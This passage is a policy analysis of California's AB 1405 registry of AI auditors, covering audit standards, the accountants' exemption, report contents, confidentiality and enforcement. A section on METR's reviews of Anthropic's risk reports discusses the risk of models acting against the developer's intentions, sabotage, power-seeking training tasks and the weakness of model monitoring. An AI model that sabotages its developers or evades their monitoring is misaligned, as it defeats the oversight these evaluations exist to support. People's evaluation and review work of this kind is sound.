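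The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that independent assessors, or internal experts who didn't build the system, take part in regular assessments. The framework is voluntary and has no pass mark, so it works better as a source of questions than as a test. Two auditors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a company follows it.

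NIST's framework can still become part of a covered AI audit. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their own frameworks. If a developer promises to follow particular steps in the NIST framework, an auditor can check whether it did.

The attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), by contrast, contain almost nothing about AI. They are the accounting profession's rules for examining and reporting on another party's claims, such as those about greenhouse gas emissions or computer security. They cover planning, evidence, the use of specialists and the wording of the conclusion. The criteria for judging a claim have to come from elsewhere, and the accountant must first decide whether they are suitable, which means relevant, objective, measurable and complete. A promise to test models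 "appropriately" would probably not be a suitable criterion.

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 deal specifically with frontier developers. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish minimum audit standards, each identifying the California law it applied to, but legislators dropped the commission. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the working groups that the agency must convene will help identify AI safety standards, though auditors do not have to follow those standards.

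Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial statements, and AI auditing has no equivalent. The draft federal bill of June 2026 would have a federal centre write standards of practice for licensed auditors.

Anthropic's proposal of the same month covers the substance of a review in more detail. An outside evaluator would get the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, and would publish a review of how rigorous the report's analysis was and whether the evaluator agreed with it about the level of risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest levels of assurance that range from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks that could withstand deception by the developer. Auditors can learn from these proposals,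 but it is too early to call any of them a widely recognised industry standard.

### One safety test under two standards

The developer that promised to test whether each model could help with biological weapons released six models in 2029. It tested five before release and the sixth nine days after. An auditor's judgment of this would depend on the audit standard.

A certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 would first ask whether the developer had documented how it tests models, what result would block a release, and who confirms before release that the requirements are met. It would interview the staff responsible and check the records for perhaps two of the six releases. If those did not include the release with the late test, the certifier might never find the problem, although the developer's own internal audit should have. If the certifier did find it, it would record a nonconformity and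 ask for the cause and a correction. The developer could then keep its certificate, because the certificate covers whether the management system works, including whether it corrects mistakes.

An accountant conducting an examination under the attestation standards would start with a claim, for example that the developer tested every new model before release in 2029. The accountant would first define "new model", "test" and "release", then get a complete list of releases, preferably from server logs because the safety team might have forgotten one. If there were only six releases, the accountant would probably check them all, comparing the date on each test report with the date customers first got access. If one test was done after release, the claim would be false, and the accountant would have to decide whether one failure in six was serious enough to change the opinion. It almost certainly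 would be if the claim was a promise about catastrophic risk.

The examination is therefore better for checking whether the developer kept its promise, and the certification is better for checking whether it has a routine for keeping such promises. Both could miss a useless test. If the developer asked the model ten easy questions and recorded a pass, the dates would still be in order. To object, an auditor would need biological expertise and a scope that included the quality of the test. Anthropic's proposed evaluators would be more likely to catch the problem, since they would have access to the models and would assess the developer's reasoning about risk.

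### How consistent AI audits are

Nobody seems to have published a study in which two firms separately audited the same company's AI controls and compared their findings, or one in which researchers planted faults and counted how many the auditors found. Without such studies, an auditor's claim to be accurate is hard to check.

The closest evidence comes from checks on compliance with New York City's law on hiring software, which requires employers to publish the results of bias audits. City staff reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to the comptroller's December 2025 report on the city's enforcement. These were not AI audits, and the two teams may have put in different amounts of effort. But the rules they were checking are simpler than a typical SB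 53 framework, so private AI auditors would probably disagree sometimes.

The July 2025 draft of AB 1405 could have led to better evidence over time, because it would have required any auditor that advertised its accuracy to publish documents supporting the claim. Researchers could have collected the documents from the registry.

### How the accountants' exemption works

A licensed accountant meets AB 1405's requirements for the audit report by following the profession's rules, as long as the report "addresses the subject matter required by this chapter". Those rules are the California Accountancy Act and the AICPA's Code of Professional Conduct and attestation standards. In attestation or assurance work, following them also satisfies AB 1405's standards of conduct, including the duty to use a competent team and any standards the agency adds later.

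The exemption covers individuals with a California licence, out-of-state accountants with the right to practise in California, and accounting firms with a state permit. It also covers a firm's employees acting within the scope of the permit, so an AI engineer at an accounting firm works under the profession's rules instead of the AB 1405 rules that apply to an engineer doing the same job at a specialist AI firm. A specialist firm can't get the exemption by hiring an accountant, because the firm itself would need a permit, and California requires licensed accountants to own most of an accounting firm.

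Accountants still have to register, file an operating procedure, keep records for ten years and comply with the whistleblower protections. The law's text exempts them only from the rules on the report to the auditee and the standards of conduct. The official summary at the top of the bill is misleading because it describes an exemption from requirements about "reporting information to the agency". Accountants must also follow recognised industry standards where appropriate ones are available. If such a standard appears for auditing AI safety controls, they must follow it even if they think the attestation standards are enough.

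The exemption is also conditional. An accountant who takes on an audit without the necessary expertise breaks the profession's own competence rule and loses the exemption. The accountant has then probably broken AB 1405's rule too.

### The two sets of rules compared

| Subject | AB 1405 | Accountants' rules | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the auditee | Barred if they would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Direct holdings by people on the audit barred, whatever the amount | Accountants' |
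| Business and other ties | Same general test | Some fixed bans, otherwise an assessment of the threat to independence | Similar |
| Self-review | Barred if the auditor materially designed, built or ran the subject of the audit | Auditor can't take over management's responsibilities, but may be able to help with design | AB 1405 |
| Job talks during the audit | Barred | Person must tell the firm and leave the audit, even if the auditee made the offer | Accountants' |
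| Former staff of the auditee | Barred for 12 months if their job materially involved the subject | Barred if the audit covers any period when they worked there | Depends on the dates |
| Impartial judgment | Required | Required | Similar |
| Competence | Team must collectively have the expertise | Team and outside specialists must collectively have it | Similar |
| Standards the agency adds | Binding | Accountant deemed to comply | AB 1405 |
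| Report | Six listed items, including fixes where appropriate | Conclusion, criteria and significant limitations, but no general duty to suggest fixes | AB 1405 |

The accountants' rule on former staff closes one of the gaps in AB 1405, because it depends on the period that the audit covers. An accounting firm would have to keep a developer's former engineer off any audit of tests from her time there, even if she had left more than 12 months earlier. But if the audit covered only the period after she left, the firm could use her within weeks.

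The looser rule on self-review matters more. Suppose an accounting firm advises a developer on how to design its release approvals, and the developer's managers make all the decisions and accept responsibility for them. AB 1405 would bar a specialist firm that gave the same advice from auditing the result if its contribution was material. The accounting firm might be able to do the audit if it concluded that the threat to its independence was acceptably low. Many firms would refuse, but the largest ones sell a lot of AI consulting and will have a reason to look for ways to accept.

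AB 1405 does not make clear how much of its list an accountant's report must include. If "addresses the subject matter" means covering all six items, the exemption changes little about the report. If it means reporting on the right controls, an accountant could leave out suggested fixes. The second reading seems more likely, because the first would give the exemption little purpose.

Accountants offer three kinds of attestation. In an *examination*, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion. A *review* gives limited assurance, and the attestation standards don't allow it for internal controls or legal compliance. In an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, the accountant carries out steps that the client has agreed to and reports the findings without an opinion. For example, a developer could ask an accountant only to compare the dates of three tests and three releases. This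 might not count as an "audit" under AB 1405, but if it does, the exemption appears to cover it because it is still an attestation engagement. A customer who sees an accounting firm's name on the report may not notice that the firm gave no opinion.

### The accountancy board's objection

The California Board of Accountancy opposed the 2025 version, which had no exemption. The Senate Committee on Appropriations quotes the board's warning that the bill would "likely create inconsistencies in who can perform the audits", in how auditors perform them and in what the reports cost. The board also expected its oversight of accountants to overlap with the agency's, and said coordinating the two could add to the cost. It thought these results would contradict the bill's goals.

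The objection about overlap was reasonable, because an accountant auditing AI under the 2025 draft would have had to follow two sets of rules and answer to two state bodies. The enacted law reduces the overlap by accepting the profession's rules and giving the board a role in complaints about accountants.

But the exemption makes the inconsistency worse. Two firms can now audit the same control under different rules on self-review and produce reports with different contents. Legislators did not resolve the board's concern about who can do the work, because they neither set entry requirements for all auditors nor reserved the audits for accountants.

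### The case for and against the exemption

Accountants argue that their profession already has what AI auditing lacks. CalCPA's *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026), a position paper from the state's society of accountants, lists licensing, ethics rules, quality controls and regulatory oversight, which it calls a "plug-and-play framework". California also requires accounting firms that do this kind of work to have another firm review a sample of it every three years. AB 1405 does not require other auditors to undergo any similar review. A second set of rules would add costs for accounting firms, which would have to work out how to satisfy both sets where they differed.

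Four of the trade associations opposing AB 1405 wanted auditors to be "standards-based and standards-bound professionals" with certified expertise and real consequences for misconduct. Accountants fit this description better than anyone else who can register, except perhaps accredited certifiers.

But the argument is about audit discipline, not knowledge of AI. A California accountant needs 500 hours of relevant experience to sign attestation reports, according to CalMatters' record of another bill, AB 1175. None of those hours has to involve AI. The peer reviewers who sample a firm's work every three years may never pick an AI audit, or may not know enough to judge it. CalCPA concedes that standards, criteria and methods for AI assurance are still developing, and it warns against moving too quickly. It also urges policymakers not to accept providers without comparable oversight, a rule that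 would benefit its members.

The strongest objection is probably that the exemption includes standards that don't exist yet. The profession's current rules on shareholdings are easier to accept because they are at least as strict as AB 1405's. It is harder to see why an accounting firm should be exempt from, for example, a future requirement that somebody on every audit of dangerous-capability tests has run such tests before. The firm would have to be competent under its own rules, but it would decide what competence meant.

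The exemption also depends on who the auditor is rather than which rules it follows. There is no equivalent exemption for a certifier that works to ISO/IEC 42006 under an accreditation body's supervision, or for a specialist firm that voluntarily adopts every AICPA rule. California's climate disclosure law suggests another approach. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA comments on assurance standards for California climate law* reports that state officials had discussed a list of acceptable assurance standards that included the AICPA's. The AICPA and CalCPA supported this and asked for additional minimum requirements for all assurance providers.

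The agency can't remove the accountants' exemption, but it may be able to work around part of it, because accountants must still follow widely recognised industry standards. If SB 813's working groups identified a good standard for auditing AI controls, including the expertise an audit team needs, and the industry adopted it, accounting firms would have to follow it.

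## The audit report and who may read it

The audit ends in a written report, whichever standards the auditor follows. AB 1405 specifies in some detail what the report must contain, but guarantees a copy only to the auditee.

### What the report must contain

The enacted text on CalMatters lists six items. For the developer that promised to test each new model for biological dangers before release, and tested one of its six models late, they might look like this:

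| Required item | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Scope and objectives | We checked whether the developer tested every model it released in 2029 before release |
| Results, with any documents needed to show their basis | Five tests were on time and one was nine days late (release logs and test reports attached) |
| Measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, if appropriate | The release software should block a launch until staff upload the test results |
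| Whether the auditee implemented and followed its internal safety standards and protocols within the scope | It adopted the testing rule and broke it once |
| Limitations of the audit | We could not see the access logs for March |
| Statement that the audit met AB 1405's requirements | Signed and dated by the audit firm |

The list doesn't include an overall verdict, so an auditor could describe several deficiencies without concluding whether the developer had complied with the law. AB 1405 also sets no deadline for delivering the report, and the auditee doesn't have to respond to it or adopt any of the suggested measures.

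The April 2025 version of the bill, which Senate Judiciary Committee staff summarised, did not include the items on internal protocols and limitations. It instead required the auditor to explain how the auditee could meet industry standards and comply with state law. The enacted list is more useful for checking an SB 53 framework, because it requires the auditor to address directly whether the company did what it had promised.

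In financial auditing, the client typically gets a short opinion and the auditor keeps the working papers. Under AB 1405, the auditee gets enough evidence to check the findings and dispute them. This could cause trouble when the evidence comes from the auditee's own staff. If an engineer told the auditor that her manager had backdated a test, the report to her employer might need to include notes of that interview to show the basis of the finding. A careful auditor would look for a log that proves the same thing.

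### Why the limitations matter

AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in the "evidence, information, systems, or access" they had. Suppose two firms audit two developers and neither finds a late test. The first firm took its list of releases from the server logs. The second asked for the logs, was refused, and used a spreadsheet that the developer's safety team had prepared. Without these disclosures, the two reports could look equally reassuring.

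*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, gives a real example. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and it disclosed in private correspondence that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. That added some uncertainty, but Anthropic had also arranged a basic human check of those tasks, which removed much of METR's concern. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had scanned its training tasks would not have thought to ask about the other 4%.

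The requirement covers only matters "within the scope of the audit". An auditor whose scope leaves out security therefore doesn't have to list the omission as a limitation, and readers have to notice it themselves.

The auditee is also the reader who least needs this part of the report, since a developer that refused to hand over its logs already knows it did. Its customers don't know about the refusal, and they may never see the report.

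### Who receives the report

Neither the auditor nor the auditee has to publish the report or file it with the state. The agency publishes information about auditors in the registry, but not their findings. It could obtain a report while investigating a complaint, but otherwise it might never see one. The audit clause that legislators cut from SB 53 would have required the results to go to the Attorney General, and even under Gujarat's old system, the regulator received every pollution report.

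The law doesn't make the report secret either. An auditee may publish it, show it to a customer or give it to an insurer, subject to its contract with the auditor. It may also disclose only the parts it likes, or commission two audits and mention only the better one. The developer in the example could truthfully announce that independent auditors had confirmed its tests on five models, and leave out the sixth. That omission could break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and California's consumer protection laws restrict misleading advertising by other companies. But a misleading statement is hard to detect without the report.

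A lawsuit is the most likely way for a report to get out when the audited company wants to keep it private. Someone who sues a company over harm from its AI can demand relevant documents, and California courts have refused to create a privilege for companies' critical reviews of themselves. A report that lists a deficiency and a way to fix it would be powerful evidence against a company that did nothing. Some companies will therefore hire auditors through their lawyers and claim attorney-client privilege, though the privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts.

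### Keeping the evidence for ten years

The auditor must keep everything it gave the auditee, and any other documents needed to show the basis of the results, for at least ten years. The enacted text doesn't specify when the ten years start, but the natural date is when the auditor delivers the report. California accountants normally have to keep audit files for seven years, but they must keep these for ten.

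The ten years for which auditors must keep their files is long enough for most lawsuits, but not for all those about children. In California, a child who suffers a personal injury can generally sue until her twentieth birthday. If a companion chatbot harms a nine-year-old in 2029, she could sue as late as 2040, but an auditor that delivered its report in 2029 could have destroyed its files in 2039.

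The duty applies to "a registered AI auditor", and the law has no rule for the files of a firm that closes or leaves the registry. A firm that leaves could argue that the duty no longer applies to it. A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would let an auditor escape the duty by leaving the registry. But a bankrupt firm may have nobody left to look after the files.

AB 1405 also has no rule on storing the files securely. After a few years, a small audit firm might hold test results, access records and descriptions of weaknesses from several competing developers. Some of this would be out of date, but a thief might still find it easier to steal from the auditor than from the developers.

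### Two rules that legislators dropped

Until the August 2026 rewrite, the bill contained a rule on confidentiality. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, an auditor could disclose confidential information about an auditee only with written permission or

- under a subpoena or summons that a court could enforce
- to defend itself in a case that the auditee had brought
- in response to an official inquiry from a regulator
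- to a prospective buyer or merger partner that had signed a nondisclosure agreement
- to another enrolled auditor for professional consultation
- to a body that reviews professional standards, ethics or quality
- where state or federal law specifically permitted it.

This list closely follows the confidentiality rule in California's accountancy regulations, which still applies to accountants. AB 1405 now has no equivalent for other auditors.

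Contracts and trade secret law cover most of what the rule would have protected. Developers rarely let an auditor in without a nondisclosure agreement, and trade secret law applies even if that agreement is badly drafted. Information that is embarrassing but not commercially valuable, such as a record that a safety committee met late, may not qualify as a trade secret, so its protection depends on the contract. A large developer's lawyers will make sure the contract covers it, but a school or small clinic buying its first audit might not think to do so.

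Dropping the rule may also have made it easier for auditors to report dangers to the authorities. Suppose an auditor learns that a developer is about to release a model whose safeguards don't work, and the developer ignores her warning. Under the 2025 draft, she could have answered the Attorney General's questions, but she could not have contacted the Attorney General first unless another law specifically allowed it. The draft's whistleblower clause wouldn't have helped, because it covered only violations by the auditor. AB 1405 now leaves the matter to her contract. The contract may be just as strict, but a court might refuse to enforce a promise to conceal a serious danger from the authorities.

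The other missing rule is the ban on knowing misrepresentation. Lying in a report can still be fraud, and the Attorney General can sue over deceptive business practices. How far an auditor is liable to people other than its client depends largely on *Bily v. Arthur Young*, a 1992 case in which the California Supreme Court considered who could sue an accounting firm over a flawed audit:

| What the auditor did | Who can generally sue |
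|---|---|
| Carried out the audit carelessly | The client |
| Made a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it | Also people the auditor knew of and intended to influence |
| Lied | Also others the auditor should reasonably have expected to rely on the report |

AI auditors would probably come under the same principles. But anyone who sues for misrepresentation must show that they relied on the false statement and lost something as a result, which will be hard for a customer who never saw the report. The draft's ban would have applied even if nobody had relied on the lie. The agency could restore both rules as professional standards. Accountants would be exempt, but their code already includes similar rules.

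### Published audits in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, does much more to get audits to outside readers. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content.

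| Subject | AB 1405 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Not required | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| Parts the auditor couldn't assess | Described as limitations | Explained, with reasons |
| Company's response to problems | None required | Within a month, a report on what it will do, or why it rejects a recommendation |
| Who gets the full report | Auditee | Company, European Commission and national regulator |
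| Public version | None required | Within three months of the company receiving the report |

The company may remove material from the public version if it is confidential, would create serious security weaknesses, would undermine public security or could harm users. It must still send the full report to the regulators, with its reasons for each kind of removal. If a platform removed an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, the regulators could therefore still read it. The first of these reports came out in late 2024.

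The system still depends on regulators having time to compare the two versions. It works partly because the audits are compulsory, so a platform can't avoid publicity by skipping the audit, as a Californian company usually can.

### What METR learned from withheld material

The public normally cannot know whether redactions matter. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some evidence, because METR read material that the public could not. These reviews assessed arguments about risk rather than compliance with California law, so they are only an indirect guide to covered AI audits, but readers of redacted audits would also have difficulty knowing whether the redactions matter.

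In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version and assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

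The public version has a long appendix on monitoring, including a section on its limitations, but someone who read all of it would probably still have thought better of the monitoring than METR did. METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions.

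A second example is how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in its public report that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Both versions can be accurate, but the public one sounds more certain that the speedup was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

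METR published that review in November alongside a broader study of the same question. For the broader study, it had seen benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviewed researchers. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Outsiders can do little to narrow that range without the redacted evidence.

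Redactions don't always matter this much. In the earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR examined five redacted passages. It asked whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It concluded that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and taught the public little about the risk, although part of one could have been published with little harm. Readers could trust the public version more because an independent reviewer had read the redacted text.

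### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

Companies have good reasons to keep some of an audit private. A report on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens might describe how to get past it. Evidence about how a model improved might help a competitor, which is both a safety and a commercial concern for frontier AI. Brinsa, citing an Associated Press story, reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, made this argument about the November redactions but conceded that they made METR's work harder to check.

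The best argument for keeping audit reports secret in California may be that secrecy encourages candour. Most covered AI audits will probably be voluntary at first, and a company that has to publish whatever the auditor finds may ask for a narrower audit or skip it. Its engineers may also be more guarded in interviews. The risk of a lawsuit already discourages candour to some extent, even when reports are secret, but compulsory publication would discourage it further.

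On the other side, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then learn each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, and scientists outside the industry, who gain less from moving fast, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that limited staff time and the need to protect intellectual property rule out complete openness. Cotra works at METR, whose reputation depends on work of this kind.

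Cotra's last argument is especially relevant to AB 1405 because the law doesn't test auditors before they register and lets the auditee choose and pay them. Published reports would be one of the few ways to find out which auditors are good. If a firm had audited 30 companies without ever finding a deficiency, customers could see that and take it into account when choosing an auditor, whereas now only the firm itself would know.

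The trade secrets argument is also weaker for most covered AI audits than it was for METR's study. METR needed to discuss how quickly unreleased models were improving, which competitors would want to know. A finding that a safety committee met two days after a release wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. An auditor could usually publish the scope, main findings and limitations, and keep the logs and test questions in the full report.

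If California makes more audits compulsory, the European arrangement, in which the regulator gets the full report and everyone else gets a redacted one, seems better than AB 1405's. SB 53 already requires developers to send the state certain safety reports, which are exempt from public records requests. For voluntary audits, a narrower rule would require a company that advertises its audit to publish the audit's scope, main findings and limitations, which would do less to discourage companies from buying audits. The agency can't easily impose this rule on the audited companies, but it could perhaps adopt a professional standard requiring auditors to include the rule in their contracts.

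## Complaints, investigations and removal from the registry

AB 1405 has no routine inspections, and the agency will seldom see an audit report, so enforcement depends on someone noticing bad work and complaining. The July 2025 draft required the agency to keep complaints and pass them on where necessary, but did not expressly allow it to investigate auditors or remove them from the registry. Senators added both powers in August 2026.

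### From complaint to removal

Suppose an engineer at an audit firm believes the firm approved a companion chatbot without testing the one-hour cap on children's sessions. Under the enacted text on CalMatters, the agency must give her a way to complain, but it decides most of what happens next.

| Step | Duty or discretion | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Provide a way to complain online | Duty | By 1 January 2029 |
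| Investigate and obtain information | Discretion | Somebody has reported a violation by a registered auditor |
| Give the auditor written notice and a chance to cure or contest | Duty | Applies only before removal |
| Remove the auditor from the registry | Discretion | Any violation of AB 1405 is enough |
| Refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority | Discretion | Any violation is enough, and no notice is necessary |

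The engineer doesn't need proof or to be a customer to file a complaint. The law has no rule on anonymous complaints. It also sets no deadline for the agency to act and doesn't require the agency to tell her whether it investigated.

If the agency investigates, it may obtain whatever information it reasonably needs to decide whether the auditor broke the law. For example, it could ask the chatbot's operator whether anyone from the audit firm ever opened a test account. AB 1405 doesn't mention subpoenas, but California's general law on state departments lets their heads issue them, and the agency could probably rely on that law.

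The chance to "cure or contest" suits small violations, such as leaving a registration number off an advertisement, which a firm can correct quickly. It is less clear how the audit firm could cure its failure to run a test. It could run the test now and correct its report, but children may have used a faulty chatbot for a year in the meantime. The law doesn't specify whether some violations are too serious to cure, or whether a firm that keeps breaking the same rule gets another chance each time. The agency decides how the procedure works, so it could perhaps limit cures to honest mistakes by regulation.

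AB 1405 also doesn't provide for suspension, so the firm could keep selling audits while it contested its removal. The companion law, SB 813, does allow suspension. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, the agency must also consider any conduct that reasonably calls an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. A firm that faked a bias audit under New York City's law could therefore lose its designation in California, but it would probably stay on AB 1405's registry because it would have broken no rule in AB 1405. The July 2026 version of SB 813, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have applied a similar list of grounds, and the possibility of suspension, to every registered auditor.

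Removal has no fixed length. A removed firm could reapply the next day, or its owner could register a new company under another name. The agency might not notice, because applicants don't have to name their owners or disclose past discipline. The agency also doesn't have to publish a list of removed auditors, so a customer would only find that the firm's number was missing from the registry, which could also mean that the firm had closed.

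### Who can read a complaint

The agency must keep each complaint while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards. This should help it notice patterns, such as four employees reporting the same shortcut over a decade.

The agency must share complaints with other state agencies, which would include the Attorney General, "as necessary for enforcement purposes". The duty doesn't cover district attorneys, because they work for counties, but nothing in AB 1405 forbids the agency from sharing complaints with them.

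The public probably won't see complaints, because AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to publish them and California's public records law exempts many investigative files. Secrecy protects honest firms from false complaints by competitors, but a hospital choosing an auditor couldn't find out if the agency had received 20 complaints about one of the candidates.

### Employees who report violations

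A registered auditor may not prevent an employee from reporting its violations to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or retaliate against one who does. The employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that her information points to a violation, so she is still protected if she is wrong. The auditor can't avoid the rule with a confidentiality clause in her employment contract.

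Trade groups opposing the bill called this protection unnecessary. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, they argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protect employees who report wrongdoing, and that another set of rules could confuse people about where to report. They were largely right about the overlap. Section 1102.5 bars employers from punishing staff who report suspected violations of state law to a government agency, and it also covers complaints to the employee's own manager, which AB 1405's clause doesn't. AB 1405's main addition is making retaliation a ground for removal from the registry. The worry about confusion seems exaggerated, since an employee can use either law.

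The protection covers "an employee", so it may exclude the outside specialists that AI auditing firms often need. For example, a biologist who works on one audit as an independent contractor may have no protection under AB 1405 if she reports the firm and never gets another contract.

The clause doesn't protect the auditee's own staff from their employer. An engineer at the chatbot company may know that the auditors never tested the cap, because she would have had to set up their accounts. She can use the agency's complaint form like anyone else. But the ban on retaliation binds only registered auditors, so her employer could dismiss her without breaking AB 1405. "An employee" arguably includes her if the auditor retaliates, for example by pressing her employer to dismiss her, but legislators probably had the auditor's own staff in mind.

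She would have to rely on other laws. Section 1102.5 probably protects her, because its wording covers reports of state law violations and doesn't require the violator to be her employer. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers and, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), requires developers to maintain internal reporting processes. Its whistleblower protection concerns catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 itself, so it fits a report that a developer skipped its safety tests better than a report that an auditor failed to check them.

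### Complaints about accountants

Accountants have a separate procedure in which every step is mandatory, unlike most of the ordinary procedure. If the agency determines that an accountant or accounting firm in good standing has violated AB 1405, it must notify the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy in writing. The board must then investigate under its existing procedures and tell the agency what it found and what action, if any, it took.

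The order is odd, because the agency has to find a violation before the board investigates whether there was one. The text also makes the agency's ordinary power to investigate subject to the procedure for accountants, which could mean that the agency cannot investigate accountants at all. If so, it is hard to see how the agency could find a violation. The most workable reading is that the agency looks into the complaint far enough to reach a view and leaves the full investigation to the board.

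The agency can probably still remove an accounting firm, since the removal clause covers every registered auditor, with no exception for accountants. The agency doesn't expressly have to wait for the board. Waiting would be sensible in most cases, though, because an accountant who followed the profession's rules has also met AB 1405's standards of conduct, and the board is the expert on those rules.

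Accountants could face heavier penalties than other auditors because the board can fine them and suspend or revoke their licences, whereas AB 1405 gives the agency no power to fine anyone. A firm that lost its accounting permit could still keep working as an AI auditor unless the agency also removed it from the registry, since AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to be accountants.

### The missing penalties

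AB 1405 lacks four common means of enforcement. California's general laws could make up for some of them.

| Missing from AB 1405 | Could general law supply it? |
|---|---|
| Penalty for auditing without registering | Probably, as a misdemeanour |
| Fine for a registered auditor that breaks the rules | Yes, but a small one, and a public prosecutor has to sue |
| Private right to sue | Partly, for people who lost money or property |
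| Routine inspections | No |

AB 1405 states no penalty for auditing without registering. This looks like the most serious gap, because removal from the registry can't deter a firm that never registered. The complaint form and the power to investigate also cover only registered auditors. By contrast, CalMatters' *AB 1175* (2025) notes that existing law makes it a crime to practise public accountancy without a permit.

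An older law probably fills this gap. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16240* makes it a misdemeanour to practise, offer or advertise an occupation without a registration that state law requires. The usual maximum for a misdemeanour in California is six months in county jail and a $1,000 fine. No court has applied the section to AB 1405, and a consultancy might argue that a single type of audit isn't an occupation, though that argument seems weak for a firm that advertises such audits. The section makes it more important to settle whether companies need to register their internal audit teams, since on the most literal reading unregistered teams could be committing a crime.

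For registered auditors, the most useful general law is the Unfair Competition Law, which the law firm Seyfarth explains bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to The UCL Practitioner's *Supreme Court reconfirms broad scope of UCL's "unlawful" prong* (2013), a violation of almost any other law can support a claim that a practice is "unlawful", even if that other law doesn't let private people sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the Supreme Court of California let customers proceed with a claim based on a federal banking statute from which Congress had removed the right to sue.

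An exception applies where legislators specifically meant to prevent private suits. An auditor could argue that it applies here because legislators wanted complaints to go only to the agency. But AB 1405 doesn't mention private suits, and the Unfair Competition Law's remedies are in addition to those in other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise, according to the text on Justia. The agency could therefore remove a firm while the Attorney General sued it over the same conduct.

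The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, and only public prosecutors can collect it (Counsel Stack, *California § 17206*, 2026). McGuireWoods reports that under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer. A developer that misleads the public about its safety tests therefore risks a penalty up to 400 times as large as the penalty an auditor would face for helping it, unless the court counts the auditor's conduct as many violations.

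Private people can sue only if they have lost money or property through the unfair practice, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* sets out. They can ask for their money back or for an order to stop the practice, but not for damages. These limits exclude many people a bad audit might hurt. For example, the parents of a child harmed by a chatbot probably couldn't use this law to recover for her suffering, though they might have other claims.

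Two California Court of Appeal decisions suggest who could sue an unregistered auditor. In one, a law office sued an online company that had allegedly undercut it by using unlicensed and unregistered staff. The decision, on Justia, allows a business to sue a competitor it never dealt with, provided the business suing lost money. A registered auditor that lost a contract to a cheaper unregistered firm could make the same argument and ask the court to stop the firm.

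Customers may find it harder to sue an unregistered auditor. In a case published by California Courts, borrowers sued a lender over an unlicensed loan, and the court held that they had not shown an economic injury. A company that received a competent audit from an unregistered firm would have a similar problem, because it got what it paid for. The law firm Severson & Werson reports that the borrowers' direct claim under the licensing statute also failed, because private people can sue directly over a breach of a statute only where a statute lets them.

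### A firm that signs reports without doing the tests

Suppose a registered firm audits 40 companies a year. It interviews a manager at each company, runs none of the tests it describes, and signs favourable reports with invented results. Even without an express ban on lying in reports, the firm would be breaking several of AB 1405's rules, including the duty to keep the documents behind each result, since there are none. An investigator who asked for the test logs would find either nothing or invented logs that didn't match the companies' server records.

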